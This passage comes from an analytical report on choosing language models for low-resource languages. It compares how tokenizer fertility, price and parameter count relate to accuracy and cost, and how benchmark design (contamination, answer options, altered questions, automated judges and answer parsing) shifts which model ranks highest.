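A tokenizer's fertility, the number of tokens it uses per word, can directly affect accuracy when documents are long. At the fertility Ovcharov measured on court decisions, 128,000 tokens would hold about 52,600 Ukrainian words with Llama 4 Maverick's tokenizer but only 32,800 with Qwen3's. A 40,000-word case file would fit with Maverick's tokenizer but not with Qwen3's, and more parameters would not help a model find a fact in pages it never received.

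### Do languages with more tokens per word get worse answers?

Most exam questions fit easily into any context window. If tokenization lowers accuracy on them too, it must be because models process fragmented words less well.

Ovcharov tested this with 347 questions on Ukrainian grammar and spelling. Llama 4 Maverick, which has the most efficient tokenizer of the seven models tested, scored highest with 57.3%. But the rank correlation between fertility and accuracy was −0.43, which is far from statistically significant, and it weakens to −0.32 if Nova Pro's fertility is 3.605. Fertility did not reliably predict accuracy in the court study either.

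Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, had much more data. They used AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages on five subjects, and measured fertility for ten models. For each model and subject, they fitted a straight line across languages:

accuracy = a + b × fertility

The slope, b, is the change in accuracy associated with one more token per word. All 50 slopes were negative. The table gives them in percentage points for three of the ten models, then the number of all ten models with a statistically significant slope. The last column counts those that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

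| Subject | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | Significant | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | −5.4 | −4.4 | −6.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Global facts | −8.4 | −4.5 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Geography | −13.1 | −12.4 | −8.2 | 7 | 3 |
| Microeconomics | −18.5 | −15.7 | −8.8 | 7 | 5 |
| International law | −9.6 | −7.3 | −4.3 | 5 | 1 |

Llama's regression line for microeconomics has an intercept of 95.3% and predicts 58.3% accuracy in a language with a fertility of two tokens per word and 39.8% in one with three. Fertility explains up to 52% of the variation in accuracy in some of the 50 regressions, but less than 10% in 14 of them. In international law, the subject closest to specialist work, only the slope for Pixtral 12B remains statistically significant after the correction.

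All 50 slopes are negative, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems because the slopes aren't independent. The ten models answered the same questions in the same languages, so if Wolof has high fertility and little training text, it will make the slope more negative for nearly every model.

DeepSeek V3 and its reasoning version, R1, share a tokenizer and a parameter count, but R1's slope is shallower in four of the five subjects, by nearly half in microeconomics. The tokenizer alone therefore doesn't determine the slope. Reasoning may help a model process words that are split into many tokens, or it may help in languages where the model is weak for other reasons.

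### Training text as a common cause

The amount of training text could produce these slopes even if tokenization had no effect on accuracy. A language with little text gets few entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so its fertility is high. The model also has few examples to train on, so it learns less of the language's words and grammar. High fertility would then be strongly linked to low accuracy across languages, but a better tokenizer wouldn't improve accuracy. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that their regressions can't separate the two explanations.

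In Latin, for example, *LAMB* (2026) reports correlations between −0.78 and −0.94 between fertility and scores on four language tasks, but cautions that part of this is probably because the tokenizers and models were trained on similar text. The paper's own model, which was trained on different text from its tokenizer, was an exception. It had the highest fertility of the Latin-specific models and also the highest scores.

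Arnett and Bergen compared possible reasons models do worse in languages such as Turkish, which build long words from many parts. They found some evidence that tokenization quality contributes. But the gap shrank most when the languages had equivalent amounts of training text, adjusted for the number of bytes each language needs to encode the same content.

One way to reduce this problem is to compare different models in the same language. Enevoldsen and colleagues did this in their study of school arithmetic by using relative fertility:

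relative fertility = a model's fertility in a language − the average for all models in that language

The seven models in Ovcharov's study average 3.23 tokens per word on Ukrainian court text. A model's relative fertility is its tokens per word minus this average, which gives −0.80 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.67 for Qwen3 32B. Subtracting the average removes anything that makes Ukrainian harder for every model, including a general shortage of text.

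The coefficient for relative fertility was only −0.04 in log-odds (p = 0.19), so a one-standard-deviation increase would lower a 50% chance of success to about 49%. This is evidence against choosing between models by fertility, at least for arithmetic.

However, this doesn't show that tokenization is harmless. If all the models split Marathi badly, subtracting the average removes the damage they share. The regression also can't separate the effect of raw fertility from that of grammatical distance from English, because the two rise together (r = 0.8).

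A test on Nepali written in Latin letters also gives buyers little reason to rely on fertility. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, trained three small models on the same 9,000 examples. Gemma 2 2B used the fewest tokens per word, 2.72, but scored worst on every measure. It was also the smallest of the three and was pretrained on the least text, so its tokenizer may have helped, but not enough to offset these disadvantages.

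Pant and colleagues also compared Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 8B, which has two and a half times as many parameters. Both models' tokenizers split the test answers identically, so the comparison holds tokenization constant. The larger model was better at predicting the correct answers, but the answers it wrote scored only 0.68 points higher on chrF++.

### Experiments that change only the tokenizer

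To separate the effect of tokenization from that of training text, researchers have to train models that differ only in their tokenizer. Regmi and colleagues did this for Nepali with models of 268 million parameters. The corrected tokenizer, which cut fertility by two thirds, reduced prediction error by 4.43% for the same amount of computation. The model using it still had lower error when the model with the faulty tokenizer trained on the same text, which took 1.59 times the computation. This is good evidence that tokenization has its own effect, though a modest one for such a large change in fertility.

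*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) compared 54 tokenizers in models of 1.27 billion parameters trained on 31 languages, measuring prediction error in bits per byte. In every language, changing the tokenizer changed the error by more than the random variation between training runs. The effect was generally larger in languages with less training text (rank correlation −0.52).

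Within a language, models whose tokenizers had higher fertility had higher prediction error and scored lower on a grammar test. This may be partly because Meister and colleagues trained each model on the same number of tokens, so models with longer tokens were trained on more text. In a similar experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues, 100 billion tokens came to 471 gigabytes of text with Gemma 2's tokenizer but only about 100 gigabytes with one that treats every byte as a token. When Meister and colleagues adjusted for the amount of text, the links between tokenizer measurements and prediction error weakened.

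Error increased when Meister and colleagues tried the obvious remedy for high fertility, which is to train the tokenizer on more text in low-resource languages. They gave the largest shares of the tokenizer's training text to the languages with the least text in the model's training. Error rose most in those languages, and Tamil, which received the largest share, had the largest increase.

The researchers suspect that the model saw the new tokens too rarely to learn what they meant. A long token for a rare Tamil word appears only when that word does, whereas the word's shorter pieces also appear in other words. The increase in error for Tamil was about half as large when the model saw each document only once instead of two or three times. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text also raised the error for that language, in all 31 languages. A small language needs some tokens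 in the vocabulary, but adding more helps only if there is enough text for the model to learn them.

Prediction error and accuracy on a task are different measures. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), Lopardo, Salim and colleagues tested 159 models from three sets. Within each set, models of the same size and language differed only in their tokenizer. One set was the 14 TokSuite models that Altıntaş and colleagues had trained on English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The best and worst of those tokenizers differed by 4.5 points in average accuracy across the five languages.

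The tokenizer affects scores, but Lopardo and colleagues found no measurement that reliably shows which tokenizer is better. Among the 29 they tested, including fertility, the strongest overall correlation with scores was 0.27. Most correlated positively with scores on some tasks and negatively on others. Meister and colleagues combined nine measurements for each language and correctly predicted the better of two tokenizers 89% of the time. However, they compared very similar models on average prediction error, which is easier to predict than exam scores across different sets of models.

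*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes training Llama 3.2 1B further on Arabic, once with its original tokenizer and once with a new Arabic one. The new tokenizer raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.72 on one cultural test and from 0.24 to 0.27 on another. These gains are small, and Arabic has far more text than most low-resource languages. None of these experiments tested medical or legal work in a low-resource language with a large modern model.

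### Tokenizers, parameter count and misspelled text

The tokenizer also affects the parameter count itself, because a model stores a set of parameters for every entry in its vocabulary. The TokSuite models differ only in their tokenizers, yet their total size ranges from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters. Lopardo and colleagues found no significant correlation between vocabulary size and average score across the five languages. The vocabulary takes up 22.6% of all parameters in Gemma 2 2B and 10.1% in Qwen2.5 3B. Two small models with the same parameter count can therefore have quite different numbers of parameters left for the rest of the network.

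Enlarging the rest of the model doesn't necessarily fix problems that start with the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues altered simple questions that most of their models could answer, using typing errors, missing accents, unusual formatting and other changes. In Turkish, a spacing mistake in *gün sayısı* ("number of days") made Llama 3.2's tokenizer split the phrase into *gü*, *ns*, *ay* and *ısı*. Such errors are common in scanned court files and hurried clinical notes.

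With these changes, the 14 models lost an average of between 17% and 27% of their original accuracy, depending on the tokenizer. Fertility didn't explain the differences. The team also trained Llama models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokenizer, which lost 26%, 26% and 22%. The general questions came from a set of only 40 per language, so small differences mean little, but making the model more than 20 times larger reduced the loss by less than changing the tokenizer could.

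## Prices, token counts and the cost of an answer

Buyers often can't find out how large a model is, but they can almost always look up its price per million tokens. In the studies that allow a direct comparison, price and parameter count are about equally weak predictors of quality. The price per token is also a poor guide to the total cost, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work.

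### How the bill adds up

Most providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes:

cost per item = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The input token count is roughly the number of words in the text times the tokenizer's fertility, plus the tokens in any instructions and worked examples. Output tokens include the answer and, in reasoning mode, all the intermediate steps.

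*Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's price list for its model-rental service, lists Nemotron 3 Super in the US at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.65 per million output tokens. At the fertility (tokens per word) Ovcharov measured, a 1,000-word Ukrainian court decision is about 3,082 tokens, so reading it costs $0.00046, and a one-word answer adds almost nothing. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to $0.0018, almost four times as much.

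Extra tokens add very little to the cost of a short question. Roy and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's less efficient tokenization of Bengali adds seven cents per 1,000 requests to the input bill for their programming texts, which average about 50 tokens in English. The added cost matters mainly to organisations that process long documents or millions of requests.

### The 13.6-fold gap in the court study

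Ovcharov reports the total cost of about 1,800 requests to each of the seven models in the Ukrainian court study:

| Model | Total cost ($) | Multiple of Maverick's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.81 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.64 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.00 | 3.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 3.61 | 4.5 |
| Nova Pro | 4.98 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.37 | 6.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10.99 | 13.6 |

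Mistral Large 3 cost 13.6 times as much as Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral's tokenizer uses 3.06 tokens per word and Maverick's uses 2.43, which accounts for a factor of 1.26. Ovcharov attributes the remaining factor of 10.8 to Maverick's low price per token.

The list prices don't support this explanation. AWS charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens for Mistral Large 3, and TokenCalc's *Mistral.Mistral Large 3 675b Instruct*, a page on a price-comparison site, gives the same figures. For Maverick, TokenCalc's *Meta.Llama4 Maverick 17b Instruct* gives $0.24 and $0.97. Mistral's input price is 2.1 times Maverick's, and its output price is 1.5 times Maverick's. Fertility and input price together explain a factor of about 2.6, leaving a factor of five unexplained.

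Longer answers from Mistral could explain some of that gap, but Maverick's reported cost is also too low. The court decisions averaged 10,800 characters, or about 3,500 tokens with Maverick's tokenizer. At $0.24 per million tokens, the input alone for 1,800 decisions would have cost about $1.50, but Ovcharov reports $0.81. Maverick may have been cheaper at the time of the tests, but Nemotron's figures have a similar problem. Ovcharov gives Nemotron's input price as $0.15 per million, less than Maverick's list price, yet reports that Nemotron cost 4.5 times as much per request as Maverick.

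One of the cost claims does fit the list prices. Ovcharov's statement that Nemotron did the work for a third of Mistral's cost is plausible, because Nemotron's input price is 30% of Mistral's and the two models have almost the same fertility.

Ovcharov also proposes saving money by using a different model for each task. Maverick would identify the type of case, Nemotron would classify the outcome, and Llama 3.3 would extract the citations. For 10,000 decisions, a fifth of which need citations, this would cost $27.94, compared with $44.22 for Nemotron alone, and the three-task score would rise from 83.1 to 85.1. The saving depends on the doubtful Maverick figure. The gain in quality comes entirely from the extraction task, where the reference lists miss many citations. Ovcharov also chose the best model for each task using the same decisions that produced the score.

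### Separating tokenization from price in Amharic

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured how 11 tokenizers split the same sentences in English and 19 African languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Amharic needed 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English. Somide then estimated the yearly bill for a chat service with a million requests a month, assuming that each request and each reply contains as much content as 1,000 English words. That is long for a chat, so the ratios between languages are more useful than the totals.

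| Language | GPT-5 ($ per year) | Gemma 4 ($ per year) | Total saving | Due to price | Due to fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 182,700 | 20,100 | 9.1× | 9.2× | 1.0× |
| Yoruba | 338,700 | 41,600 | 8.1× | 9.2× | 0.9× |
| Amharic | 1,345,300 | 49,500 | 27.2× | 9.2× | 3.0× |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 1,629,700 | 175,000 | 9.3× | 9.2× | 1.0× |

Somide attributes a factor of 3 in the Amharic saving to fertility and a factor of 6.4 to price, but these multiply to 19, not the 27 in the table. The 6.4 is the ratio of the input prices alone ($2.50 and $0.39 per million tokens). The output prices, $10 and $0.97, differ by a factor of 10.3. With equal numbers of input and output tokens, the combined price ratio is 12.50 / 1.36, or 9.2, and multiplying that by 3.0 gives the full saving.

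Switching from GPT-5 to Gemma 4 reduces the number of tokens in Amharic but not in Bambara written in N'Ko, a West African script that both tokenizers split into very small pieces. In Yoruba, Gemma 4 needs about 13% more tokens than GPT-5, but its lower price per token far outweighs this. Even in Amharic, where token count matters most, the lower price accounts for more of the saving than the reduction in tokens.

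The prices are uncertain. Somide lists GPT-5 at $2.50, which is the price Roy and colleagues give for GPT-4o, an older model. Somide's price for Gemma 4 is well above AWS's US price for Gemma 4 31B, which is $0.14 for input and $0.40 for output. At AWS's price, the Amharic service would cost about $20,000 a year instead of $49,500.

Exchange rates can change the bill too. By Somide's figures, a dollar cost 900 naira in January 2024 and 1,361 in June 2026. A Nigerian company with the same usage and the same dollar prices would pay 51% more in naira.

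None of these calculations accounts for whether Gemma 4's Amharic answers are as good as GPT-5's. If the cheaper model makes more mistakes, the company also has to pay someone to find and correct them.

### What determines the price of a token

A model's active parameters mainly affect how much a provider spends on computation, and its total parameters mainly affect how much the provider spends on memory. Memory costs money even when nobody is using the model, but a provider can spread that cost by processing many customers' requests at once. A popular large model can therefore be cheaper to run per token than a small one with few users. Output tokens cost more than prompt tokens because the model has to produce them one after another, whereas it can process prompt tokens together.

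Competition and profit margins also affect the price. The developer of a closed model controls who may sell it, but anyone with suitable hardware can offer an open-weight model, so hosts have to compete. Providers rarely publish their costs for individual models, so outsiders can't tell how much of a price is margin.

AWS's US prices show how loosely price follows size:

| Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | Input price ($ per million tokens) | Output price ($ per million tokens) |
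|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 / 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 14B | 14 / 14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 / 4 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 / 31 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 / 12 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 / 41 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 / 70 | 1.95 | 2.56 |

Within the Ministral family, the larger model costs more, but the increase in price is proportionally smaller than the increase in size. The two Gemma models cost almost the same, although one has about eight times as many active parameters as the other. Llama 2 70B is the oldest model in the table and by far the most expensive. Its input price is nearly four times that of Mistral Large 3, which has almost ten times as many parameters.

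The same weights can also have different prices. In July 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, listed Gemma 4 26B at $0.07 for input and $0.35 for output. AWS charges nearly twice as much for input. AWS also charges about 55% more for Nemotron 3 Super in London than in the US. Customers pay 75% extra for priority service and get a 50% discount if they accept slower processing. For a given model, all these options use the same parameters, so the difference in price doesn't indicate the quality of the answers.

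### Reasoning length and the finance exams

Sugiura and colleagues recorded how many tokens each model used on their Japanese finance exams and calculated the cost from list prices. These are some of the results without tools, at each model's highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Score (%) | Output price ($ per million tokens) | Tokens per question | Cost per question ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8 | 50.00 | 10,900 | 0.555 |
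| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | 50.00 | 4,800 | 0.248 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8 | 3.75 | 6,600 | 0.025 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 10.00 | 14,300 | 0.145 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.9 | 15.00 | 16,600 | 0.253 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1 | 0.29 | 23,500 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 62.5 | 0.47 | 43,200 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 58.2 | 2.09 | 29,000 | 0.061 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra have the same list prices, but Fable costs more than twice as much per question because it writes more than twice as many tokens. Fable scores 2.2 points higher.

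Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are the same size, but K3 costs 1.74 times as much per question because its price per token is 1.5 times as high and it uses 1.16 times as many tokens. K3.1 Pro is also the better model, which a buyer could not infer from the models' sizes or prices.

Mistral Large 4, Qwen3.8 Flash and three other open-weight models sometimes kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 131,072 output tokens, without giving an answer. For Mistral Large 4, one such failure costs about $0.27, more than four times its average cost per question.

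Every model with an adjustable reasoning setting scored higher and cost more at its maximum than at its minimum. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat all the open-weight models even on its low setting.

Whether a better model is worth its price depends on what a mistake costs. Moving from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash adds 1.8 cents per question and raises the score by 15.7 points, or about 11 cents for each additional correct answer. Moving from Gemini to Claude Fable 5 adds 53 cents per question and raises the score by 7 points, or about $7.60 for each additional correct answer. Both figures are approximate because some questions give partial credit. An accounting firm would pay $7.60 to avoid an error in a client's tax return, but a company sorting routine queries might not.

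### The cost of using other European languages

In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) measured costs in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the EU. Nine models played 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain related words, or negotiating how to divide a set of items. The score combines the share of games a model completed with how well it played them. The games test general language use, not specialist work.

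Across all the models, the median language other than English cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower. In Irish, the median model cost 2.2 times as much as in English and achieved 58% of its English score.

A model can cost more to run in a low-resource language and still perform as well as it does in English. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese and 91.8 in English, though the Maltese games cost $33.10 to run and the English ones $24.70. Gemma 4 26B completed the Maltese games for only $0.67 but scored 34.2. It earned far more points per dollar than GPT-5.4, but its score is too low for a user who needs a model that can follow instructions in Maltese.

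A new tokenizer can also raise costs even if list prices stay the same. Hakimov and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models use roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than earlier Claude models, so reading a document costs about 30% more at the same price per token.

Claude Opus 4.8 used about 50% more tokens per word than the median model across the EU languages, ranging from 11% more in Bulgarian to 92% more in German. If another model used the median number of tokens per word and had half the input price per token, reading the same text with Opus would cost 2.2 times as much in Bulgarian and 3.8 times as much in German. Per-token prices alone would suggest that Opus costs twice as much in both languages.

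### Is price a better guide than size?

Three of these studies give enough information to compare how closely size and cost follow performance in the same set of models:

| Models and test | Correlation | Size and score | Cost and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, Ukrainian court decisions (three tasks) | Rank | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Six models, Ukrainian court decisions (classification) | Rank | 0.43 | 0.31 |
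| Nine open-weight models, Japanese finance exams | Pearson | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Five open-weight models, dialogue games in 30 languages | Rank | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Cost predicts scores better than size in two rows and worse in the other two, but the differences are too small to mean anything with so few models. The cost figures for the court work are also doubtful, for the reasons given above. On the finance exams, the correlation between cost and score depends on the two Kimi K3 models as heavily as the correlation between size and score does. Without those two models, the rank correlation between cost and score is −0.11.

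One advantage of price is that buyers can look it up for closed models. In the finance study, cost and score have a rank correlation of 0.61 across all 12 models, including the three closed ones. In the dialogue games, the correlation is 0.87 across all nine models. Part of this second correlation comes from how the study measured cost, because a model that breaks the rules and ends a game early uses fewer tokens and also scores lower. But the output price alone, which doesn't depend on how the games went, still has a correlation of 0.78 with the score.

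Much of the link between price and performance comes from the gap between expensive closed models and cheap open ones. In the dialogue games, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest prices and beat every open-weight model in all 24 EU languages. Price was less useful for choosing between those two, since Opus cost 27% more to run and scored about ten points lower. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a closed model that is both cheap and good.

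### Running a model on your own hardware

An organisation that hosts a model itself pays for hardware, electricity and staff instead of tokens. Ovcharov writes that this can cut costs by a factor of ten, but doesn't give a calculation. The saving depends on how busy the hardware is. Suppose a suitable server costs $10 an hour, or $240 a day. At the $0.00201 per request that Ovcharov reports for Nemotron, a law firm would need to send about 119,000 requests a day before the server became cheaper, and the server would have to be able to handle that many.

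Mistral Large 3's weights are openly available, although Ovcharov incorrectly states that the model can be used only through paid online services. Hakimov and colleagues list it as an open-weight model and link to the weights on Mistral AI's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The practical obstacle is its size, since at two bytes per parameter it needs about 1,350 gigabytes of memory, compared with 240 for Nemotron 3 Super. For a court or hospital that can't send its documents to an outside company, total parameter count is therefore a very good guide to cost, even though it predicts accuracy poorly.

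Inefficient tokenization is also a problem for self-hosted models. Roy and colleagues point out that the extra tokens use memory and slow down answers instead of adding to a bill. On their Bengali texts, Qwen2.5 7B's tokenizer produced nearly three times as many tokens relative to English as GPT-4o's did. A school that switched to Qwen to avoid per-token fees would have to process all of those tokens on its own computer.

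## How test design changes which model wins

Cost comparisons are useful only if the buyer knows how accurate each model is, and measured accuracy depends partly on the test. In the Ukrainian court study, adding worked examples to the prompt reversed the ranking of two Qwen3 models, and Nemotron led when scored against labels it had helped to decide. Test data, answer format, translation and scoring can also change the apparent effect of model size.

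### Test questions in the training data

Ogunade's comparison of three classifiers in African languages began with an audit of the test itself. AfriXNLI is a translation of part of XNLI, an older benchmark that developers also use to train models. Ogunade checked it for contamination in three steps:

1. Compare the two benchmarks word for word. Of the 1,050 English sentence pairs in AfriXNLI, 1,047 appear verbatim in XNLI's evaluation data.
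2. Read each model's published description. The developers of the two smaller models list XNLI's development set, the part meant for tuning a model, as training data. The largest model's description mentions data in 15 languages but not which parts.
3. Compare each model's accuracy on the development set with its accuracy on the test set, which developers are supposed to keep for the final evaluation. A model that has trained on only one of them should do much better on that one.

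| Model | Parameters (millions) | English development set (%) | English test set (%) | Swahili test set (%) | 15 other African languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 118 | 88.7 | 76.0 | 62.2 | 41.0 |
| mDeBERTa | 278 | 100.0 | 89.0 | 74.2 | 54.5 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 560 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 52.3 |

The two smaller models do 11 to 13 points worse on the English test set than on the development set, as their descriptions suggest they would. XLM-RoBERTa doesn't drop at all and gets every English test question right, but it gets only 52.3% right in the 15 languages that XNLI doesn't cover. Its training data probably included the test set too, although Ogunade can't confirm this.

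On the English and Swahili test sets, accuracy rises with every increase in size, and the largest model beats the middle one by 11 points in English and almost 24 in Swahili. In the 15 other languages, the largest model is 2.2 points behind the middle one. A test in only English and Swahili would show a strong effect of size that probably comes from contamination.

The data for the 15 other languages may be contaminated too, because the models could have seen the same sentence pairs in English. But none of the three steps requires access to a model's training data, so a buyer could repeat them for any translated benchmark.

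### With and without answer options

A multiple-choice test can instead hide the advantage of larger models. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 English medical questions from four benchmarks. They compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger model averaged 8.7 points higher, or 7.2 when they replaced two models of undisclosed size with open models of known size.

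The lead was 13.4 points on MedBullets, which describes clinical cases, but only 1.3 points on PubMedQA, where the model judges whether a study's abstract supports a claim. The abstract supplies much of the information needed to answer, which may be why size matters less there.

Nananukul and Kejriwal then hid the answer options on the other three benchmarks, so the models had to write their own answers. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Mean accuracy across the 12 main models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The larger models' average lead grew from 10.1 points to 13.4, and the lead grew for all six developers.

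Some models that were almost level with options were far apart without them:

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | With options (%) | Without options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 27 | 86.1 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 35 | 85.0 | 54.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 84.9 | 57.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 84.5 | 53.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 | 84.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 83.3 | 46.5 |

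When the questions include answer options, MedGemma 27B scores higher than Mistral Large 3, which has 25 times as many parameters, but it scores 8.6 points lower than Mistral when the options are removed. Across the 12 models of known size, the rank correlation between total parameters and accuracy is 0.78 with options and 0.92 without.

The drop may have causes other than the missing options. Qwen3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question in the multiple-choice test, where it ran in reasoning mode, but only about 530 when the options were hidden. Less reasoning could explain some of its 37-point loss. Some questions also make little sense without options, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a type of tooth, which has many possible answers. These questions lower every model's score, so 50.9% probably understates the models' knowledge.

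Contamination doesn't seem to explain the larger models' lead. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. But on questions that only the larger of two models answered correctly, the larger model's reconstruction rate was 6.5 points below its usual rate. When given the first half of a question and the benchmark's name, models completed the question nearly word for word in only 10 of 2,160 attempts.

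Faulty answer keys can also change which model wins a very close comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 keys and found 125 to be wrong, outdated, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Removing those questions moved DeepSeek V4 Flash ahead of the much larger V4 Pro, by 89.9% to 89.6%. The order of the other models stayed the same.

### Polish medical exams with altered questions

Polish has far more text than most of the languages in this report, but some of the best evidence on how test design affects results outside English comes from Polish exams. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) collected about 38,000 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, and tested 21 models. Some of the questions came from English versions of the exams.

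They started with the prompt. An earlier study had included a sample answer to show the format, and models tended to repeat the letter in the sample. Lasik and colleagues removed it and allowed the models to produce only the letters A to E. They then altered 68% of the questions in one of four ways:

- For questions that list several statements, the model had to identify all the true ones instead of choosing from ready-made combinations.
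- For questions with options such as "C and D are correct", they removed those options, and the model had to select every correct answer.
- In some questions, they replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct".
- In others, they removed the options and had DeepSeek V4 Pro judge the written answers.

Two Polish models, Bielik with 11 billion parameters and PLLuM with 70 billion, changed places each time:

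| Test | Bielik 11B (%) | PLLuM 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions, earlier prompt | 55.0 | 39.4 |
| Original questions, new prompt | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| First three types of altered question | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Written answers | 42.6 | 46.4 |

The smaller model appears much better under the earlier prompt. The new prompt adds almost 18 points to PLLuM's score and less than one to Bielik's. Among the 20 models whose names give their size, the rank correlation between size and score rises from 0.45 with the earlier prompt to 0.64 with the new one.

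An average over several exams can also hide a failure on one or two of them. Qwen3.5 9B gains 20 points overall with the new prompt, but its scores on the Polish-language exams barely change. Its scores on the two English exams rise from 2.4% to 78.5% and from 1.1% to 56.9%. The new scores show that the model could answer many of the questions, so the earlier low scores almost certainly came from the format of its output.

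On the altered questions, Bielik's lead comes mostly from those where no option is correct. In the Polish versions, Bielik recognised this 16% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for PLLuM. Bielik and PLLuM were about equally good at identifying true statements.

On this type of question, "None of the answers is correct" is always the right answer, so a program that always chose it would score 100%. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored 58% to 61% on these questions in Polish, ahead of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on all five exams. But it scored only 20% and 16% on the English versions. Lasik and colleagues concluded that MediPhi was biased towards that option in Polish. A fairer test would include questions where the option is present but wrong.

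Qwen3.5 122B, the best model overall, averaged 77.3% on the original questions but 47.0% on the first three types of altered question. A hospital that assumed the model could answer 77.3% of clinical questions would considerably overestimate its ability.

### Translated questions and automated judges

Many tests in low-resource languages are translations from English, so a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the translation is bad. *HealMed* compared scores on machine-translated medical questions with scores on the same translations after medical experts had reviewed them. It used the change in English scores to adjust for random variation between runs, since the English text was the same both times.

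On multiple-choice and inference questions, models' scores rose or fell by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, the largest changes among the eight translated languages. Some of this is probably noise. The six datasets have about 600 questions per language between them, so one answer can change a dataset's score by about a point, and these averages ignore direction, so gains and losses don't cancel out. The experts also changed only about 1% of the words in Zulu, although even one word can matter.

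For open-ended questions, the expert-reviewed versions produced lower scores in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The average changes were small, at 0.06 to 0.12 on a five-point scale. *HealMed* suggests that the language model judging the answers may have favoured wording close to the literal translation. It doesn't report whether the changes altered the ranking of the models.

Enevoldsen and colleagues also compared machine-translated and human-checked Icelandic versions of their arithmetic problems. Average scores on the two versions were not equivalent within a margin of one percentage point. Converting the English problems from imperial to metric units made no meaningful difference.

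Automated judges are more reliable in some languages than in others. When medical experts scored 45 of the *HealMed* answers in each of three languages, the judge's scores were within one point of theirs for 96% of answers in Thai, 89% in Chinese and 64% in Japanese. *HealMed* did not include this check for Swahili or Zulu, where the models' answers had the most language errors.

In the Polish study, the judge accepted 270 of 743 written answers and the medical experts accepted 220. The experts were stricter about invented or misused medical terms. If small models make more of these mistakes, a lenient judge will make the gap between small and large models look smaller than it is.

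### Reading an answer from the output

Even when every question has a single correct letter, the scoring program has to find the letter the model chose. Mahadi and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on 199 Bangladeshi bar exam questions, each in Bangla and English:

- An exact parser accepts only a line in the required format, such as "FINAL ANSWER: (B)".
- A lenient parser searches the whole response for an answer letter.
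- Direct scoring adds the beginning of that line to the prompt and checks which of the four letters the model considers most likely to come next.

Qwen3.5 2B scored 4.0% with the exact parser, 33.2% with the lenient one and 51.0% with direct scoring. After legal training, it scored 54.0% with all three. The measured gain from training was therefore 50 points with the exact parser and 3 with direct scoring. Before training, the model used the required format in only 5.8% of its responses, so the exact parser mostly measured whether the model had learned the format.

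Which version of Gemma 4 E2B scored higher depended on the scoring method. The trained version scored 10.1 points higher than the original with the exact parser, but 2.5 points lower with direct scoring.

The same problem can affect comparisons between model sizes. With direct scoring, Qwen3.5 2B beats the 0.8B version by 51.0% to 48.0%. But the 0.8B model used the required format in 80.7% of its responses, so it would almost certainly be far ahead under the exact parser.

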